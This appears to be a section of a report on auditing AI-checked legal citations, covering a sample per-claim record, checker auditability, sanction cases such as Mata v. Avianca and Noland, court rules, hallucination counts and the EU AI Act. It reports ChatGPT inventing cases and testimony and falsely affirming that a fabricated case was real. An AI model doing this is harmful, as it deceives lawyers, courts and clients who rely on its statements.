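A judge, client or opposing lawyer usually wants to know whether a particular citation is sound and how the office that filed it decided that it was. An error rate only describes a checker's performance over many citations, so these readers also need a stored record that links the statement to its source and each check to its outcome.

### A record for one citation

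The table shows a record for the contempt citation from the first example, *In re Dyer*. The case and the quoted words are real, but the models, checks, dates and reviewer are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Answer | Draft memo 3, saved in full on 1 December 2026; written by Model A, version of 9 November |
| Claim | Only a "specific and definite" order can support civil contempt |
| Citation as drafted | *In re Dyer*, 322 F.3d 1178, 1191 (9th Cir. 2003), introduced by "holding" |
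| Source and version | CourtListener's text of the opinion, fetched 1 December; copy saved, file fingerprint 4b7e… |
| Passage | "violated a specific and definite order of the court", page 1191 |
| Lookup | One match for 322 F.3d 1178; name, court and year agree |
| Quotation search | Exact match on page 1191 |
| Support check | Model B, version of 20 October, temperature 0, prompt 7, whole opinion supplied. Verdict: supported. Full output saved |
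| Later treatment | Not checked |
| Human decision | J.O. read page 1191 on 2 December and changed "holding" to "stating", because the court was repeating a settled test. Do not file until someone has run a citator |

The fingerprint, or hash, is a short string that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single letter of the file produces a different string, so an auditor can confirm that the saved opinion is the one the checker read. A Westlaw copy would have a different fingerprint even if the court's words were identical, because the page markers and editorial notes differ. The record must therefore include the passage itself and, for a statute, the dates when that version was in force.

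The office should save the model's output as well as its settings, because others may be unable to reproduce the verdict if the vendor has changed or withdrawn the model. It should also note how much text the model received. In the casino example, the correct verdict differed between the cited page and the whole opinion.

The "not checked" entry prevents a common misunderstanding, because a blank field would not show whether the check found no problems or nobody ran it.

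Some claims concern the facts of the dispute, and their source is a transcript or exhibit. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports a case in which ChatGPT invented police testimony, which a record limited to legal authorities would not have covered.

The record should also include corrections. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees in Delaware's Court of Chancery. The defendants complained to the court that the plaintiffs' brief contained made-up quotations and points of law. A day later, the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted that he had revised the brief with an AI tool and had not checked the citations. He filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally.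 Brinsa adds that the lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and that the firm, which had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees, was not sanctioned.

If each claim has its own record, removing the quotation marks from a sentence closes only the quotation check. The check on whether the case supports the sentence stays open until someone compares the two.

### What each method leaves behind

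Checking methods differ in how much an outsider can verify afterwards.

| What the checker leaves | How an outsider can recheck it | Possible without trusting the checker? |
|---|---|---|
| A database match | Look up the citation in any database that has the case | Yes |
| A failed database match | Repeat the search there and elsewhere | Partly, since the database may have gained or lost records |
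| A located quotation | Open the opinion at that page | Yes |
| A missing name or relation | Search the source for the name, or read it for the relation | Yes for a name; a relation takes some judgement |
| A model's written rationale | Look for each passage it quotes | Only for the quoted passages |
| A bare score | Run the same model on the same text | No |

Flags are often easier to audit than passes. HalluGraph names the missing entity or relation behind each flag, so a reader can look for it in the source. A pass has no such detail to check, and if the program never extracted a false obligation from the answer, that obligation won't appear on any list. To find this kind of error, an auditor needs the complete list of what the program extracted to compare with the answer.

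An auditor has to read the whole opinion to recheck a "not found" verdict, so the record should state which text the checker searched and whether that text was missing any of the opinion.

A model's rationale can't serve as evidence by itself, because models sometimes quote words that aren't in the opinion. The office can make the rationale more useful by requiring the model to copy out the sentence it relies on, then using ordinary code to search the opinion for that sentence. If the code finds it, the auditor can see where it appears and only needs to judge whether it supports the claim. Otherwise, a person reviews the verdict.

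Scores are the hardest part of the record to audit. If the office saved the ten sampled answers used to compute a semantic entropy score, an auditor could group them again and check the arithmetic, but that wouldn't show whether the answers are right about the law.

### Two cases with worthless checks

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury suit against an airline, the plaintiff's lawyers filed a brief on 1 March 2023 that cited decisions ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had answered that it was. On 25 April, they filed what appeared to be copies of the opinions. Castel (2023), in *Order to Show Cause*, listed these copies of "non-existent judicial opinions" among the reasons for considering sanctions.

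Judge Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000. According to ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*, they also had to write to each judge falsely credited with one of six invented opinions and enclose the fake opinion and the sanctions ruling.

The lawyers could have filled in most of the fields in the table above. They had an answer, a source text, a check and a verdict, but all four came from ChatGPT. The source in an audit record has to come from a court or a database that the drafting model can't write to.

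In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California lawyer used ChatGPT to improve his appeal briefs. WisBlawg (2025), the University of Wisconsin law library's blog, reports that 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were fabricated. Mixon writes in *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction* that the lawyer had also run the brief through Claude, Gemini and Grok. The California Court of Appeal fined him $10,000, told him to give his client a copy of the opinion, and had another copy sent to the State Bar.

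A complete log of that work would show that three more models had processed the brief, but not that any of them could detect a false quotation. Evidence of that ability comes from testing the checker against labelled errors, as the previous section described.

The GPT-5 agent in Liu and colleagues' tests, which could open and search the opinions, caught 95% of planted misquotations. The conclusion of Mixon, the managing attorney at the court that decided *Noland*, that AI cannot verify AI is therefore too broad. It is unclear what the lawyer in *Noland* asked the other models to do, or whether they could open the cited cases. A reader could settle the second point from a log of the sources each model consulted.

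An office can also use good records to test its checker. If it stores every verdict, it can draw a random sample of the citations the checker passed and have lawyers label them. If a model version later turns out to miss a certain kind of error, the office can find every document that version checked.

### What lawyers must do

Lawyers who sign a filing in US federal court already certify, under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, that its legal arguments have a basis in law, to the best of their knowledge after a reasonable inquiry. The audit record is evidence of that inquiry. The court in *Noland* was stricter, requiring the responsible lawyer to personally read and verify every citation, whether or not it came from AI.

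The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) applies lawyers' existing professional duties to generative AI, including the duties to work competently, protect clients' information, be honest with courts and supervise others' work. How much checking a lawyer must do depends on the tool and the task. The opinion is advisory, since each state sets its own binding rules, and it does not require a log. But a lawyer who checks less because earlier tests went well will need a record of those tests.

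US courts have no common rule on AI in filings. Some judges require disclosure that a filer used AI, others require a certificate that someone checked the output, and many rely on the ordinary rules for filings. In 2023, Judge Brantley Starr, a federal trial judge in Texas, began requiring lawyers to certify that a person would check any AI-drafted text against print reporters or traditional databases. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed its own certificate that year but dropped it in 2024.

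*Fifth Circuit Sanctions Opinion Gives Practical Advice for AI Use* (Coale, 2026) describes *Fletcher v. Experian*, in which the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 for several hallucinated citations and for evasive answers about them. The federal trial court for southern Texas has a standing order that cautions lawyers and people representing themselves against using AI without checking its output, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*. One judge there sanctioned a lawyer whose brief cited only one real case, which opposing counsel had supplied.

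Some newer rules focus on the citations themselves. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a state rule change, apparently Florida's judging by the docket number, that requires filers to verify that the authorities "exist and are accurately cited". This rule covers invented citations from any source, whereas a disclosure rule depends on the filer knowing and admitting that AI produced them. A certificate still does not show which text the signer read or what they found there.

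Records also help establish who was responsible. The judge in *Mata* held the firm jointly liable because he found no exceptional circumstances to excuse it. In a Delaware case, three lawyers broke conduct rules but only two received $3,000 sanctions, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The third, the local counsel, said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. A dated entry for each reviewer would show when they received the brief and what they checked.

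### An opponent's invented citations

The court in *Noland* found the appeal frivolous but refused to award legal fees to the other side. The opposing lawyers had not reported the fabricated citations, and seem to have learned of them only when the court ordered the lawyer who used them to explain them. LawNext's *A new wrinkle in AI hallucination cases* (2025) suggests this may be the first decision to touch on whether lawyers have a duty to detect and report an opponent's fake citations.

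Bloomberg Government's *Detecting AI Misconduct by Opposing Counsel Is a Lawyer's Duty* (2025) takes the decision to mean that such checks are best practice and "financial self-defense". The word "duty" in the title goes further than the ruling, because the court refused to compensate lawyers who had missed the problem but did not punish them for it.

A federal judge in New York ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false AI citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. A law office that looks up an opponent's citations when a brief arrives and saves the results can show the court what it found and when.

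### How many filings, and what happens to the lawyers

The most widely used count comes from Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reported on 23 November that his database had reached 2,334 cases. In mid-October, about two thirds of the listed cases (1,492 of 2,184) came from the United States, according to the software company Vaquill (2026).

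Langham, writing for the Maryland State Bar Association in July 2026, used the same database to count American cases by year.

| Year | US cases | Monetary sanctions | Disciplinary referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11 | not given | not given |
| 2024 | 37 | not given | not given |
| 2025 | 524 | 97 | 59 |
| 2026, to late July | 668 | 58 | 21 |

Langham sees rapid acceleration in these figures, but the worldwide quarterly counts that Robert reports fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376. The fourth quarter had 117 by late November. Both trends can be true if cases rose steeply until early 2026 and then began to decline. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better models and tools, and does not consider hallucinations a major problem. Liu and colleagues, who had identified more than 1,000 affected filings, argued that the problem was growing and would not correct itself. The 2026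 figures are evidence against that forecast, although the counts for the latest quarters may rise as Charlotin finds more decisions.

The share of American cases with a monetary sanction also fell, from 19% in 2025 to 9% in the first seven months of 2026. Some of the later cases may still lead to sanctions.

These counts include only errors that somebody noticed, so they probably miss many misrepresentations of real cases. They also depend on what each tracker includes. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* covers only cases where AI produced the false content, not all fake citations, and Charlotin acknowledges making judgement calls. Lee's *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (2026) counts suspected cases as well as confirmed ones.

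Three decisions from late 2026 show how courts and tribunals treat lawyers who can't account for their citations:

- On 1 October, the US Board of Immigration Appeals published a precedent, *Matter of Mike Singh SETHI, Attorney* (Mullane, 2026), suspending a lawyer for six months. It matched a suspension by the Ninth Circuit over a brief with AI hallucinations and false statements about his use of AI.
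- On 24 November, Ohio's Supreme Court indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer, partly for citing four invented cases. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) explains that a federal judge had asked her for copies of the four. She filed 1,395 pages of case law that did not include them, then brought three different cases to the hearing before admitting she had used AI. The suspension also covered neglect of other clients.
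- On 4 December, Nebraska's Supreme Court struck two fictitious citations from a criminal appeal brief, along with the arguments based on them, and referred the lawyer for possible discipline. She could not explain where they came from, and denied using generative AI to write that section.

The Nebraska court did not determine whether AI was involved. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) points out that one incident tracker nevertheless listed generative AI as the system responsible, while accurately reporting the lawyer's denial. A saved drafting history might have shown whether AI was used.

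### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act imposes record-keeping duties on high-risk AI systems. These include systems intended to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to particular facts. They also include systems intended for similar use in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration.

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The company that supplies it and the court that uses it must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and the supplier must state the accuracy figures in the instructions for use.

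The Act doesn't require a record for each claim. It lists minimum log contents only for certain biometric systems, so a court's legal research system could comply without storing the source passage for each statement. It also sets no maximum hallucination rate.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in this category, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). They apply to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028.

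Most work by lawyers falls outside this category. A law firm that uses AI to research a client's question, draft a brief or check an opponent's citations is not acting for a judicial authority. Purely administrative uses in courts, such as removing names from judgments, also fall outside it. A lawyer serving as an arbitrator could be covered when using AI to interpret the law or apply it to the dispute.

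### Confidential records and paid sources

A complete audit record can reveal what a client told the lawyer, which arguments the lawyer considered, and why some were dropped. Formal Opinion 512 advises lawyers to get a client's informed consent before entering information about the case into a tool that learns from its inputs. General wording in an engagement letter is not enough. A log on a vendor's computers raises similar concerns, because the lawyer may not control who can read it or when the vendor deletes it.

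American law protects many communications between lawyers and clients, and much of the material that lawyers prepare for litigation. Whether this protection covers a particular log depends on the court and on how the office created and shared it. An office should therefore decide what to store before a dispute over disclosure begins.

One solution is to keep two linked records. The first contains the citation, the source, the passage and the results of the lookup and quotation search, which the office could show to a judge once it has filed the brief. The second contains the prompts, drafts and reviewer's notes, and stays private. The first can include a fingerprint of the second, so that if a court later orders disclosure, the office can show that nobody has altered the private record since the fingerprint was made. Anyone who sees only the first record can verify the citation but can't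 reconstruct how the model produced the text.

A record that the office shares in full may still be useless to someone who can't open its sources. If the record identifies a decision only by its Westlaw number, a reader needs a subscription to find it. Liu and colleagues note that judicial opinions are in the public domain but not always free to obtain, since PACER, the federal courts' document system, charges by the page. They also report that people without lawyers account for a rising share of AI hallucinations in court filings each year. These people are the least likely to have access to commercial databases, so they are the least able to check an opponent's citations or their own.

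An office can reduce the problem by recording the court, docket number and date of each decision, and attaching the text of the opinion. The reader can then check a quotation without paying, but still needs an independent copy to rule out forgery, as *Mata* showed. Checking whether a later court has overruled the case is harder without a subscription, because CourtListener does not yet have a finished citator. Liu and colleagues warn that if responsible use of AI comes to require a paid database, hiring a lawyer may be cheaper and less risky for some people than representing themselves.
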